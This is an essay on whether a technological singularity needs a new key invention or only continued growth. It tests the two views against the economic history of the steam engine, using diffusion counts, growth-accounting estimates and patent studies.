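# Whether a technological singularity needs a qualitative breakthrough or only quantitative growth, and what the steam engine shows

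## The question, its terms and the two readings of the steam-engine analogy

A technological singularity is a hypothetical shift to technological and economic growth far faster than any before it. Most writers who expect one think machines able to do the work of human minds would set it off, but they disagree about what has to happen first. Some believe a key invention is still missing, and they point to the steam engine, which many people credit with starting the Industrial Revolution. Others believe existing technologies only need to keep improving and spreading. They also point to the steam engine, because engines pumped water out of mines for generations before they changed much else.

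That both sides can use the same machine is partly a matter of history and partly a matter of words, "breakthrough" above all.

### Good, Vinge and the word "singularity"

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The term now means a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems and each round speeds up the next. Good's argument does not strictly establish that speedup, because a series of machines that each design a better one accelerates only if the next improvement does not become too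 much harder to find.

Good expected new ideas to come first. He thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine required a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, and he proposed a theory of how the brain physically stores meaning and memory. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later machines, he wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" On this view, a gain in understanding starts the cycle of machines designing machines, which then produces further new principles.

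The word "singularity" had a looser meaning at first. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that John von Neumann had talked about ever-accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought von Neumann meant normal progress. Vinge used the word more narrowly, for the creation of minds greater than human. Without such minds, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

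Vinge called the creation of such minds a "breakthrough" and listed four ways it might come about. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". The link between people and computers might become so close that one could fairly call the users superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human intellect directly. Vinge wrote that all but the biological route depend largely on better hardware, which had improved along a steady curve for decades. Based on that curve, he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

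The network route to a singularity requires hardly anything beyond more of the connections, bandwidth, storage and speed that existed in 1993. Vinge thought the Internet, treated as a combined human and machine tool, was progressing faster than his other candidate projects and might bring on the singularity first. He also imagined that the researchers who set off the singularity would be baffled and protest that they had been "just tweaking some parameters".

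Vinge expected the software to be tricky and to involve many false starts. He also described how the singularity might never happen. Engineers would fail to automate the design work needed for further hardware progress, performance would level off, and no machine would ever wake up. People would have extremely powerful computers but no singularity. So Vinge uses "breakthrough" to mean the result. He thinks hardware growth contributes most to reaching it, but he leaves open whether growth is enough.

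Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term in the literature and noted that Vinge's essay alone uses several. The largest groups of meanings are accelerating change, a horizon past which nobody can predict, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence, meaning minds far beyond the human level. The answer depends heavily on which meaning is used. If a singularity is accelerating change, as it is for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the existing trend only has to continue. If it is an intelligence explosion, somebody has to build a system good enough at AI research to produce better systems that continue the process. Sandberg also lists a meaning that he calls "phase transition", a shift to new forms of organisation. This meaning may make a singularity a qualitative change by definition, but it doesn't specify what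 would cause the change.

Even on Kurzweil's own account, the smooth overall growth curve depends on new ideas. As Sandberg summarises it, a method such as shrinking the transistors on a chip gives exponential growth until engineers exhaust its potential. They then switch to a fundamentally different approach, and the growth continues.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, proposed that all careful accounts of the singularity combine acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. By "discontinuity" he means a turning point in human history, which could last anything from a few hours to several decades, so it does not exclude slow change. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden treats as a powerful critic, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but not discontinuity, because he sees no reason to call the next step more important than earlier ones in the growth of complex systems.

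### One engine, two arguments

People usually make the comparison with steam in a sentence or two, and it helps to write out the steps. The key-invention argument goes roughly like this:

1. The steam engine was a new kind of machine, not more or better of an old kind.
2. It opened the industrial era, in which economies grew much faster than before.
3. A singularity would open another era of that sort.
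4. Such an era needs a key invention to open it.
5. So a singularity needs a key invention of its own, and growth in existing technology will not bring one about.

The gradual-growth argument starts from the same engine:

1. The first steam engines made little difference to the economy.
2. Steam came to matter only after more than a century of improvement and diffusion, which is the spread of an invention among its possible users after its first use.
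3. So what made the difference was growth in a technology that already existed.
4. A singularity would come about in the same way.
5. So growth in existing technology is enough, and nobody has to wait for a key invention.

The historical premises can all be true together, because an engine can be a new kind of machine in one century and matter to the economy in the next. The problems are in the other steps. Premise 4 of the key-invention argument generalizes from one case, and its reading of that case is disputed, since it is far from obvious how much of the faster growth was due to steam.

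The gradual-growth argument goes wrong, I think most readers will notice, at step 3.

The growth of steam power started from an invention, so the century of gradual improvement that followed can show at most that growth was enough once the engine existed. For AI, the answer therefore depends almost entirely on whether the counterpart of the first engine already exists. Someone who thinks today's neural networks are that counterpart can accept that a new era needs a key invention and still expect no further one. But the slow history of steam is also consistent with a long wait for the key invention, if neural networks are closer to water wheels.

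Kurz (2012), in *Schumpeter's new combinations*, describes how the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter distinguished invention, innovation and imitation. An invention is a new device or method, which in Schumpeter's view has almost no economic relevance until it succeeds in the market. Innovation is that first successful introduction, typically by someone other than the inventor. Other firms then see the profits and copy it. Output rises, the price falls, and firms that still use the old method begin to make losses, so they modernise or go out of business. In this last stage, called diffusion, the gains reach most people as cheaper goods and higher real incomes. The key-invention argument dates the new era from the invention, while the gradual-growth argument dates it from the diffusion.

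The line between invention and diffusion is not always sharp. A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. The usual examples are steam, electricity and the computer. A steam engine built to pump water from a mine could not drive a ship until somebody designed a version that suited ships. So what is called the diffusion of such a technology may include a fair amount of invention.

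### Four things that people call a breakthrough

"Qualitative breakthrough" can mean a new principle, a jump in a trend, a change in growth rate or a threshold effect. These often occur together, so people confuse them, but each can occur alone. Suppose, for example, that an industry's pumps raise 100 tons of water for a shilling, and that the makers have improved this figure by 2% a year for as long as anyone remembers.

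A *new principle* is a device or method that works in a way its predecessors did not. The best-known illustration comes from Schumpeter's *The Theory of Economic Development* (1934). He held that some economic changes consist of arbitrarily small steps, as when a small shop becomes a great department store through continual adaptation. But however many mail coaches you put on the road, he wrote, "you will never get a railway thereby". Vinge similarly doubts that a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life.

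Schumpeter's "new combinations", however, cover more than new principles. They include new markets and new ways to organise an industry, and he says that a new method of production need not rest on a scientific discovery. He also grants that ordinary growth is often a condition of discontinuous change, although it does not create that change by itself.

Now suppose that one of the pump makers brings out a pump that works on an entirely new principle. It raises 102 tons for a shilling, and next year's model raises 104. Only the principle has changed, since the old trend would have given the same figures. Improvement continues at 2% a year, and mine owners have little reason to behave differently.

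A *trend jump* is a single step that gains as much as many years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, a maker might build a pump of the old design on a much larger scale, so that it pumps 149 tons for a shilling, up from 100 the year before. At the earlier rate of 2% a year, that gain would have taken twenty years. Improvement then returns to 2% a year. Neither the way the pump works nor the long-run growth rate has changed. The gain came from the size of the step itself, not from a smooth rise past some critical value.

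A *growth-rate change* is a lasting rise in how fast technology or the economy grows, not only in its level. It may be hard to notice at first. Suppose that the makers start to share their drawings, and improvement goes from 2% a year to 4% and stays there. After one year the best pump raises 104 tons instead of 102, which is too small a difference to call a jump. After thirty-five years it raises about 395 tons instead of 200, although nobody has found a new principle or crossed a critical value. Of the four, this is the closest to the definition of a singularity. A trend jump worth a century of progress would not be a singularity if growth then went back to 2%.

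A *threshold effect* is a large change in outcome produced when a smoothly rising quantity passes a critical value. For example, water heated at sea level by one degree a minute only gets hotter between 20 and 99 degrees Celsius. At 100 degrees it boils, and with continued heating over the same flame it becomes a gas that fills well over a thousand times the space. For the pumps, suppose that a team of horses raises 120 tons for a shilling. Pumps that start at 100 tons and improve by 2% a year reach 119.5 tons in the ninth year and 121.9 in the tenth. If the owners of a thousand mines care only about cost, none of them wants a pump until year ten, when they all do, even though the pumps improved by the same 2% that year as in every other.

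Sandberg describes an AI version called "linear takeover", in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low level while human intelligence stays constant. People notice little until the machines pass through the narrow range of human intelligence, and then the change looks sudden. He groups this with an economic model by Robin Hanson, in which the price of machines that can replace workers keeps falling. Once the price is low enough, machines replace people and the economy grows at least ten times as fast as it does now. The model does not assume that faster economic growth speeds up technological progress. Growth speeds up because the price crosses a threshold, without a new principle appearing at that point.

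These distinctions make it easier to see what is wrong with the two arguments about steam. The key-invention argument moves from a new principle to a change in growth rate, and calling both a "breakthrough" hides the gap between them. The gradual-growth argument moves from the absence of a trend jump, since steam improved slowly, to the claim that no new principle is needed. Neither step is valid as it stands. The best support for gradual growth is probably a threshold effect, in which more of the same produces something different. But this requires that a threshold exist and that growth reach it. Heating cooking oil past 100 degrees, for example, changes little because oil does not boil at that temperature.

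### Choosing the measure afterwards

Whether progress in the pumps that overtook horses was "continuous" depends on the measure, which a historian can choose afterwards. Tons per shilling improved smoothly, but the number of mines with pumps went from zero to a thousand in about a year.

One objection to the popular claim that inventions, including the steam engine, continue earlier trends is that the claim is too easy to satisfy. Any machine can be measured in dozens of ways, such as by fuel, power, weight, price, speed or the number in use, and at least one of these measures is likely to be smooth over some stretch of years. If one smooth measure is enough, then practically no history could count against the claim, and we can learn nothing from it about what the next invention will be like.

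Suppose that an AI system rewrote itself a thousand times in a week, and each version was 1% better than the one before. The last version would be about 21,000 times as good as the first, yet a graph of quality against version number would show no sudden jump. A historian could truthfully report that AI had advanced by small steps, like every other technology, but anyone who had lived through that week would find the report absurd.

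People who see breakthroughs everywhere have the same freedom. The number of steam engines once went from zero to one, and by that measure every invention is a leap. Sandberg finds that attempts to date "paradigm shifts" across history are often loose. One equation for such shifts, by Gerald Hawkins, uses five data points and converges on the year 2053. Theodore Modis collected evolutionary turning points and found that an S-shaped curve fitted them best, with the present about halfway along it. Kurzweil re-plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. Sandberg warns that it is easy to pick data points that suit one's expectations, consciously or not, and that recent events look more dramatic because they are close to us.

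In an essay, Schumpeter used the term "creative response" for a firm or an industry doing something outside existing practice. He observed that one can always understand such a response after the event, but practically never before it. If he is right, a smooth path reconstructed later is weak evidence that anybody could have extrapolated it at the time.

Anyone testing whether progress was continuous should choose the measure before looking at the result, and choose one that tracks what people cared about. They should plot it against calendar time rather than version numbers, because people live in calendar time. It also helps to decide beforehand how many years of earlier progress, gained in a single step, would count as a jump. The claim that progress was continuous can then turn out false, which makes it worth testing.

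We cannot choose a measure in advance for events that have already happened, so the nearest substitute is whatever buyers paid for at the time. Mine owners paid for coal and wanted water out of the mine, so duty, the work an engine does per bushel of coal, is a fair measure of pumping engines. It is a poorer measure of locomotives, which also have to move their own weight. We also cannot tell from duty whether steam changed the economy's growth rate, because that depends on how many engines were at work as well as on how good each one was.

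## How steam power spread and when it raised economic growth

To tell when steam affected the economy, we need to know how many engines people built, where they built them, and how much of the country's power and income came from them. Economic historians have worked this out in fair detail for Britain.

### Counting the engines

In 1967 the historian John Harris suggested that 1,330 might be a conservative total for the steam engines built in the eighteenth century. John Kanefsky recalls in *Steam Engine Building in the Eighteenth Century* that he was writing a doctoral thesis on how power technology spread in Britain when he joined forces with John Robey, who was compiling a card index of individual engines. In 1980 they published a survey based on a list of 2,191 engines. The updated list that Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann used in *The early diffusion of the steam engine in Britain,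 1700–1800* (2011) contains 2,279.

Kanefsky (2024) warns in *Explanation of the Database* that the list records when each engine was first built, not how long it ran. It therefore cannot be used to work out how much steam power was in use in a given year. An engine that was moved from one mine to another may appear twice, while some small engines do not appear in the records at all. The count is uncertain even for the best-documented maker, the firm of Matthew Boulton and James Watt. The list has 479 of its engines, but Jennifer Tann found only 449 in the firm's papers.

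Most of the engines counted were of two designs: Thomas Newcomen's, from the early 1710s, and Watt's, which burned much less coal and was first used successfully in 1775. Builders put up about four engines a year between 1710 and 1733, when a patent covered Newcomen's design and its owners charged royalties of up to £350 a year. From 1734 to 1774 they put up about eleven a year. From 1775 to 1800 they put up about 42 a year, for a total of 616 Newcomen engines and 479 Watt engines. More than half of the engines built in this last period were therefore of the older design, although a better one was on sale.

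### The S-shaped curves

People who study diffusion usually find that it follows an S-shape. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Nuvolari and colleagues fitted curves of this kind to the running total of engines in each county that had at least ten. The simplest is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−a(t − b)))

Here N(t) is the number of engines built by year t, K is the total at which building stops, b is the year the curve reaches half of K, and a sets how steeply it climbs. The total grows at a yearly rate of a × (1 − N/K). This is close to a constant percentage rate while N is tiny compared with K, and it falls towards zero as N approaches K.

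For Newcomen engines in Durham, a coal county in the north-east of England, the fitted values are K = 112, a = 0.059 and b = 1771. The curve gives about 25 engines in 1750 (112 / (1 + e^(0.059 × 21))), 56 in 1771 and 95 in 1800, a little below the 103 on the list. Early growth is just under 6% a year. The curve takes about 75 years (ln 81 / a) to rise from 10% to 90% of K, from roughly 1734 to 1808. At its steepest, it adds fewer than two engines a year.

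Steam engines spread at very different speeds in other counties. Newcomen engines took about 38 years to go from 10% to 90% of their final level in Lancashire, but 130 years in Warwickshire. In Scotland they hardly spread before about 1760, when the Carron ironworks opened in Stirling and, presumably, made it easier to get cylinders. On average, the rise from 10% to 90% took 68 years for Newcomen engines and 18 for Watt engines.

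Fuel economy was probably only part of Watt's advantage. Local craftsmen built most Newcomen engines for local customers. Boulton and Watt sold across the whole country and gave distant customers booklets on how to erect and run an engine. They also made the horsepower a standard unit, so a mill owner could work out how large an engine to buy.

Some of the fitted curves are very unreliable. Cumberland had 23 Newcomen engines by 1800, but its curve levels off at 564 and reaches its midpoint in 1878, with a standard error of 325 years. The data cover only the start of the S-curve, so curves with many different ceilings would fit about equally well. The Watt curves are fitted to only 25 years of engine building.

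### Coal prices and local thresholds

Nuvolari and colleagues also compared the number of engines each county acquired between 1775 and 1800 with its coal price and industries. Coal cost about 6 shillings a ton in the cheapest county and nearly 47 in the most expensive. Among the 41 counties with known prices, each extra shilling per ton was associated with about 0.7 fewer Newcomen engines. The number of Watt engines had no clear relation to the exact price, which makes sense because they burned less coal. In a rougher comparison of all 84 counties, those with expensive coal had about 6.2 fewer Newcomen engines and 3.6 fewer Watt engines than otherwise similar counties with cheap coal.

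In the comparison of all 84 counties, those with more water wheels had more Newcomen engines, probably because the engine moved too unevenly to drive machinery well and many owners used it to pump water over a wheel instead. In one version of the analysis, each extra blast furnace was associated with about 0.35 more Watt engines. Cotton mills had no clear relation to either type of engine. Counties with more wool mills had slightly fewer Newcomen engines in some versions, since Yorkshire's wool industry adopted steam quickly and the West of England's did not. These are associations between counties, so they do not prove that furnaces or coal prices caused anyone to buy an engine.

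Still, differences in coal prices may explain why steam spread so gradually. The thousand mine owners in the pump example all switched in the same year, but real buyers paid very different prices for coal, and some had a good stream next to the mill. Buyers therefore differed in how good an engine had to be before they would switch, and slowly improving engines met those thresholds one after another over many decades. An individual mine owner could switch abruptly while the national total rose smoothly. An S-curve alone cannot confirm this explanation, because a contagious disease spreads along a similar curve for different reasons.

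### How growth accounting works

A count of engines doesn't tell us how much they added to the economy. For this, economists use growth accounting, which divides economic growth among its sources:

growth of output = (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share of income × growth of labour) + growth of total factor productivity

Total factor productivity is the growth that remains after we subtract the effect of extra capital and labour. Economists treat it as a rough measure of technical progress and better organisation.

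Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, applied this method to British output per worker, with separate terms for steam. In his accounts, steam adds to growth when workers get more steam power to work with and when each unit of steam power gets cheaper to supply.

Between 1850 and 1870, for example, owners of stationary engines, which drove pumps and mills, earned about 1.2% of national income from them, and steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year. Multiplying the two gives 0.06 percentage points of growth a year. To calculate the second part of the engines' contribution, Crafts multiplied the fall in the yearly cost of a horsepower by the number of horsepower in use. The saving came to about 1.2% of GDP over the twenty years, or another 0.06 points a year. Stationary engines therefore added 0.12 points a year to the growth of output per worker.

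### Steam's contribution, period by period

The 2003 working paper covers stationary engines and railways. The published version, *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2004), adds steamships, which hardly mattered before 1850. All figures in the table are in percentage points a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total, 2003 | Steamships | Total, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
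| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

In the first period Watt's engine made steam power much cheaper, but there was too little of it to matter for economic growth. In 1800 Britain had about 35,000 horsepower from steam and 120,000 from water. By 1830 each supplied about 165,000, and steam engines made up only 1.5% of the country's capital. Steam power in a Lancashire cotton mill cost £20.4 per horsepower per year in 1830, the same as in 1800.

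The jump in steam's contribution to economic growth after 1830 came from railways, mostly because investors put so much money into them. The Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830, and by the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track. Between 1850 and 1870 stationary engines caught up somewhat, as better boilers let mills run on high-pressure steam and the yearly cost of a horsepower fell from £13.4 to £8.0. Steam's contribution peaked in this period, about a century after Watt patented his engine in 1769 and well over a century after Newcomen's first engines. After 1870 railway building slowed, but steamships and mill engines kept the contribution fairly high.

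Whether 0.4 points is a lot depends on the comparison. An earlier paper, *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts 2001), attributed 2.4% of the growth in GDP per person to steam for 1800–1830 and nearly 24% for 1830–1860. Nearly a quarter is a large share for one technology, but most of the growth came from other sources.

The peak came late even though steam horsepower per worker grew by between 3.9% and 5.2% a year in every period from 1760 to 1910. At the start, steam engines earned only 0.1% of national income, so 4.3% growth in horsepower per worker added just 0.004 percentage points to economic growth. By 1870–1910 they earned 2.2%, so 3.9% growth added 0.09 points. The contribution from extra engines rose more than twentyfold because steam had become a larger part of the economy. Crafts (2010) concludes more generally in *The contribution of new technology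 to economic growth* that even very important technologies have small effects on total productivity at first.

### Electricity and information technology

Electricity raised growth more than steam did, and took less time to do so. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, estimated that electricity added 0.54 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker in the United States between 1899 and 1929. His 2001 estimate for the 1920s alone was nearly one point. Information and communications technology added 0.68 points a year in the United States from 1974 to 1990, 0.87 from 1991 to 1995, and 1.79 from 1996 to 2001.

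The delay before the main boost to growth also got shorter. Crafts estimates that it was about 80 years after Watt's engine, but only about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. The economist Robert Solow had joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts replied that computers had affected productivity quite fast by historical standards, and that the real puzzle was why people expected so much of them. Edquist and Henrekson (2006), in *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth*, also found a long delay between invention and productivity gains for all three technologies. The IMF (2025) attributes the delay partly to reorganisation, since employers had to move workers into factories to use steam and rebuild production lines to use electricity.

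Crafts's dates look more secure than his ranking. His figure for electricity includes 0.24 points from spillovers, which are gains outside the new technology, such as better factory layouts once wires replaced driveshafts. His figures for steam include none. Without spillovers, electricity added 0.30 points a year, less than steam at its peak. American statistics also adjust computer prices for improving quality, but nobody has done this for steam engines. Crafts estimates that the adjustment raises the computer figures by slightly less than 0.2 points. Without it, information technology added about 0.5 points a year before 1990, against 0.41 for steam in 1850–1870. However, this compares steam's best two decades with the early decades of computing, and steam added practically nothing in its own early decades.

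### What the accounts leave out

Steam's effect could be larger than the table shows if it had spillovers. The table includes railways, but only the money and work they saved in transport. If railways also let firms move to better places, or if steam engines led inventors to design better textile machines, those gains would appear elsewhere in the national accounts and would not be credited to steam.

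Crafts thinks this mattered little before 1850. Canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow into large industrial centres, so the railways changed little about where firms settled. The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann also pointed out that inventors first developed all the major textile machines for other sources of power. In a deliberately generous estimate, Crafts credited steam with all the productivity growth in cotton between 1830 and 1860, which was about 2% a year. Cotton output was about 10% of GDP, so this would add 0.2 percentage points a year.

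He grants that spillovers may have been much larger after 1850. The Corliss engine, which first came to Britain in 1861, ran smoothly enough to encourage larger factories, built closer together, and steamships let countries specialise more. These gains came late, so they would raise the peak in steam's contribution to growth but barely change its small early contribution. Some historians dispute the low early figures, and some argue that firms adopted steam more widely than the usual data imply.

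More fundamentally, a small contribution does not show that the economy could have done without steam. In *Steam Power and British Industrialization to 1860* (1978), von Tunzelmann calculated that if Watt had never invented his engine, Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower. At the growth rates of the time, the economy would have made that up in about three weeks. However, the calculation removes only Watt's engine, not all steam power, and it stops in 1800, before most of the growth in steam.

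Growth accounting also can't show how fast the economy would have grown without steam, as Crafts himself says. That depends on what investors would have done with their money. The economic historian Robert Fogel held that they would have earned a normal return on something else, so only the savings from cheaper power and transport should count. On his view, steam's contribution in 1850–1870 falls from 0.41 percentage points to 0.21.

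But the accounts may also understate how much depended on steam. They value each horsepower at roughly what it cost, which is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of losing a few engines, but not all of them. In 1907 steam supplied about 9.7 million of the 9.8 million horsepower that British industry got from steam, water and wind. It is hard to see how water wheels, which supplied 178,000, could have replaced it. The historians Carlo Cipolla and E. A. Wrigley regard steam as the breakthrough that let Britain run on its stock of coal and so grow faster. Nuvolari and colleagues consider this view compatible with Crafts's estimates of when steam raised growth, because it concerns whether growth could have lasted without steam.

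### What the figures do to each argument

The key-invention argument requires steam to have started the industrial era, but British growth sped up before steam contributed much to it. Crafts puts British GDP growth at 0.6% a year for 1760–1780 and 1.7% for 1780–1831. Steam was adding only 0.01 or 0.02 percentage points at the time. Growth rose again to 2.4% for 1831–1873, and Crafts thinks steam explains part of the faster productivity growth in that period. But from 1850 to 1870, cheaper steam power and rail transport accounted for only 0.20 percentage points of total factor productivity growth of about 0.75% a year.

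Other inventions could still have opened the era. Crafts attributes 0.46 of the 0.78 percentage points of yearly growth in output per worker between 1780 and 1860 to a few modernised industries (cotton, wool, iron, canals, ships and railways). The argument may therefore survive if a group of inventions replaces the steam engine, though it would no longer be about one key invention. It could also rest on Wrigley's point that steam kept growth going when a lack of power might otherwise have stopped it. Steam would then be necessary for the later stages of the era, but not the cause of the first speedup.

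The gradual-growth argument fits the history better. The first engines made little difference, and steady growth in horsepower eventually had a large effect. Its weak point is the phrase "existing technology". Between 1800 and 1830 steam horsepower grew nearly fivefold while mill engines barely improved, yet steam added only 0.02 percentage points a year to growth. The large gains came with locomotives, high-pressure engines and the boilers that made high pressure safe enough to use. It is a stretch to call all of these existing technology, since Newcomen's and Watt's engines ran on steam at little more than the pressure of the air.

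Both arguments also face the problem that steam never produced anything like a singularity. For one kind of machine to add ten percentage points a year to growth just because people had more of it, its owners might need to earn 25% of national income while the amount per worker grew by 40% a year. For stationary steam engines at mid-century, the figures were 1.2% and 5.2%. A general-purpose technology can therefore transform an economy over a century without producing the kind of growth that either side is trying to predict.

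AI could differ from steam by helping with invention itself, an effect these accounts were not designed to capture. Steam engines pumped water and drove spinning machines, but people still had to design the next engine. In *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, Crafts (2021) argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was "the 'invention of a new method of invention'", which raised technological progress in the long run. He thinks AI could have a similar effect because it may make research and development more productive.

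## How much progress comes from large inventions and how much from small improvements

Steam needed further inventions, such as the locomotive, before it mattered much to the British economy. It may have been unusual, so it helps to look at other inventions and at attempts to measure how much progress comes in large steps.

### Mokyr's two kinds of invention

Most historians who discuss this question use two terms that the economic historian Joel Mokyr introduced in *The Lever of Riches* (1990). *Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero, 2021) quotes his definitions. A macroinvention is one in which "a radical new idea, without a clear precedent" appears more or less from nothing. A microinvention is a small step that improves or adapts an existing technique.

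These definitions classify inventions by novelty, not by economic gain. A macroinvention is therefore close to what this report calls a new principle, and it may have hardly any effect. John Barber's gas turbine and Robert Stirling's hot-air engine were both radically new, but neither did much for the economy before 1850, partly because the technology of the time was not good enough to exploit them. Small improvements can add up to a great deal. English watches became cheaper by an average of 1.3% a year between 1685 and 1810, a total fall of about 80%. Mokyr (2021), in *‘The Holy Land of Industrialism’*, attributes this to a finer division of labour and to learning by doing.

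Mokyr thinks each kind of invention needs the other. Edmund Cartwright's power loom worked, but its defects greatly limited its use until Thomas Johnson and Richard Roberts improved it. Microinventions need something to improve, and Mokyr expected them to run into diminishing returns without new macroinventions. If he is right, we can't divide the power loom's benefits between Cartwright and the people who improved it, just as we can't divide a field's area between its length and its width. We can still estimate how much a technology improved at each step, which is the purpose of most of the measurements below.

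A good idea may also go unused until people can build it. Mokyr points out that Leonardo da Vinci's machines, Cornelis Drebbel's submarine and Blaise Pascal's calculator were often sound in concept but beyond the workmanship and materials of their day. He credits Britain's lead in the Industrial Revolution largely to its most skilled craftsmen, who made up perhaps 2% of the labour force. So even where a new era needs a key invention, someone may have thought of it long before, and what is missing may be the craftsmanship to build it.

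### Allen's argument from prices

Mokyr originally argued that macroinventions were lucky discoveries that did not respond to economic forces. Robert Allen, another economic historian, disagreed in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009). He argued that even if an idea comes easily, turning it into a working machine takes years of costly experiments, which few people will pay for unless they expect a good return. That return depends on prices. In eighteenth-century Britain, wages were high and coal was cheap, so it was profitable to develop machines that used capital and energy in place of workers.

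Suppose a machine costs £10 a year in coal and capital and does half of one worker's job. Where workers earn £25 a year, the machine saves £12.50 in wages and is worth having. Where they earn £15, it saves only £7.50 and its owner loses money. On this account, an idea can go unused for decades until wages or fuel prices pass the point where someone will pay to develop it. A gradual change in prices can then bring about a radical invention, which makes the invention a kind of threshold effect.

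The coal half of the argument explains steam engines better than it explains the other inventions of the time. Crawford (2022) lists several that did not depend on steam. Water drove Richard Arkwright's first spinning machines, horses pulled the mechanical reaper, and Henry Maudslay built his earliest machine tools to make locks. Josiah Wedgwood reorganised his pottery works without a new source of power. Many of these changes raised productivity tenfold or more before anyone added steam power. Crawford grants that they might have levelled off without steam, but he thinks it would be an amazing coincidence if so many unrelated inventions had appeared together without a common cause.

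His examples weaken the wage half less, since a spinning machine saves labour whether a river or an engine turns it. They count more strongly against the idea that one key invention opened the industrial era. Crawford looks for the common cause in new ways of thinking. McCloskey (2009), in *Science, Bourgeois Dignity, and the Industrial Revolution*, attributes it to a new respect for people in business, and argues that science contributed little before about 1900. Like the pump makers' sharing of drawings, either change would speed up improvement without any one new principle, but it would do so in many trades at once. Both changes are hard to measure, though, and could be partly a result of growth.

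### Testing the two accounts on patents

Nuvolari and colleagues tested Mokyr's and Allen's ideas on all 13,070 patents granted in England from 1700 to 1850. To separate important patents from trivial ones, they counted how often the engineering and legal literature of the period mentioned each patent, how many of ten modern reference books listed it, and how many of nine biographical sources included its inventor. They corrected the counts for decade and industry, then built a single score from what the three counts had in common. James Watt's patent for the separate condenser, the part that let his engine burn much less coal, scored highest, and patents for perpetual-motion machines scored lower than the rest, as expected. The researchers treated the top 0.5%, about 65 patents, as macroinventions.

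Slightly more than half of the macroinventions had appeared by 1800, compared with 16% of the microinventions. This fits Mokyr's view that large ideas come first and streams of improvements follow. Microinventions also clustered in time, and their yearly number tended to be higher when GDP was higher. The researchers found no such pattern in macroinventions and conclude that luck played a large part in them.

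That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because it is based on only 65 macroinventions in 151 years. The researchers' estimates imply that the underlying rate of microinvention varied by about 24% around its trend. With an average of 86 microinventions a year, that variation makes the variance of the yearly count nearly six times what chance alone would produce. If the rate of macroinvention varied by the same 24%, the variance would rise by only about 2%, too little to detect in a series this short. One of the fitted curves also shows macroinventions increasing thirtyfold, from about one every forty years in 1700 to about three every four years around 1800. Luck does not explain an increase that large, though it may explain why a particular invention came in 1769 and not 1775.

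The evidence for Allen's account is mixed. Of the macroinventions patented before 1800, 38% saved labour in practice, compared with 15% of all patents, mainly because so many macroinventions were machines. Inventors seldom admitted that they aimed to save labour, since people worried about unemployment. But a machine may save labour even if high wages weren't the reason someone developed it. The evidence goes against Allen's expectation that macroinventions would come from outsiders to a trade, since a patent held by an engineer had about three times the odds of being in the top 0.5%.

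The score's main weakness is that it measures fame. An invention may rank highly because historians like stories with heroes and textbooks copy one another. The data also leave out inventions without an English patent, such as the spinning mule.

*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou, Seru and Taddy, 2021) avoids the problem of fame by comparing the wording of American patents from 1840 onwards. It counts a patent as important if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. By this measure, breakthroughs came in waves. The apparent conflict with the English result may arise because the paper covers another country, mostly in a later period, and counts far more patents as breakthroughs, which makes waves easier to see. The method is also biased towards patents that introduce popular new words, even if the devices are ordinary.

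### Small changes in rayon plants

Neither patent study measures how much money an invention saved. Samuel Hollander's *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965) does, using cost records from the chemical company DuPont. Hollander traced the falling cost of rayon, an artificial fibre, to particular changes in the company's plants. He classed each technical change as major or minor by how difficult it had been to develop, not by how much it saved. In most of the plants, the minor changes together cut costs by more than the major ones.

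This is probably the most direct evidence that small improvements can matter more than large ones. But Hollander studied one product at one company, after other people had invented the process. The changes he classed as major were major for a rayon plant, but none compares with the invention of rayon itself. Like the history of steam, the study therefore supports the gradual-growth argument only where the key invention already exists.

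### Inventions that several people made

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. We would not expect several people to make the same invention at about the same time if inventions depended mainly on rare genius. Ogburn and Thomas thought these cases occurred because enough knowledge had accumulated to put the next step within many people's reach.

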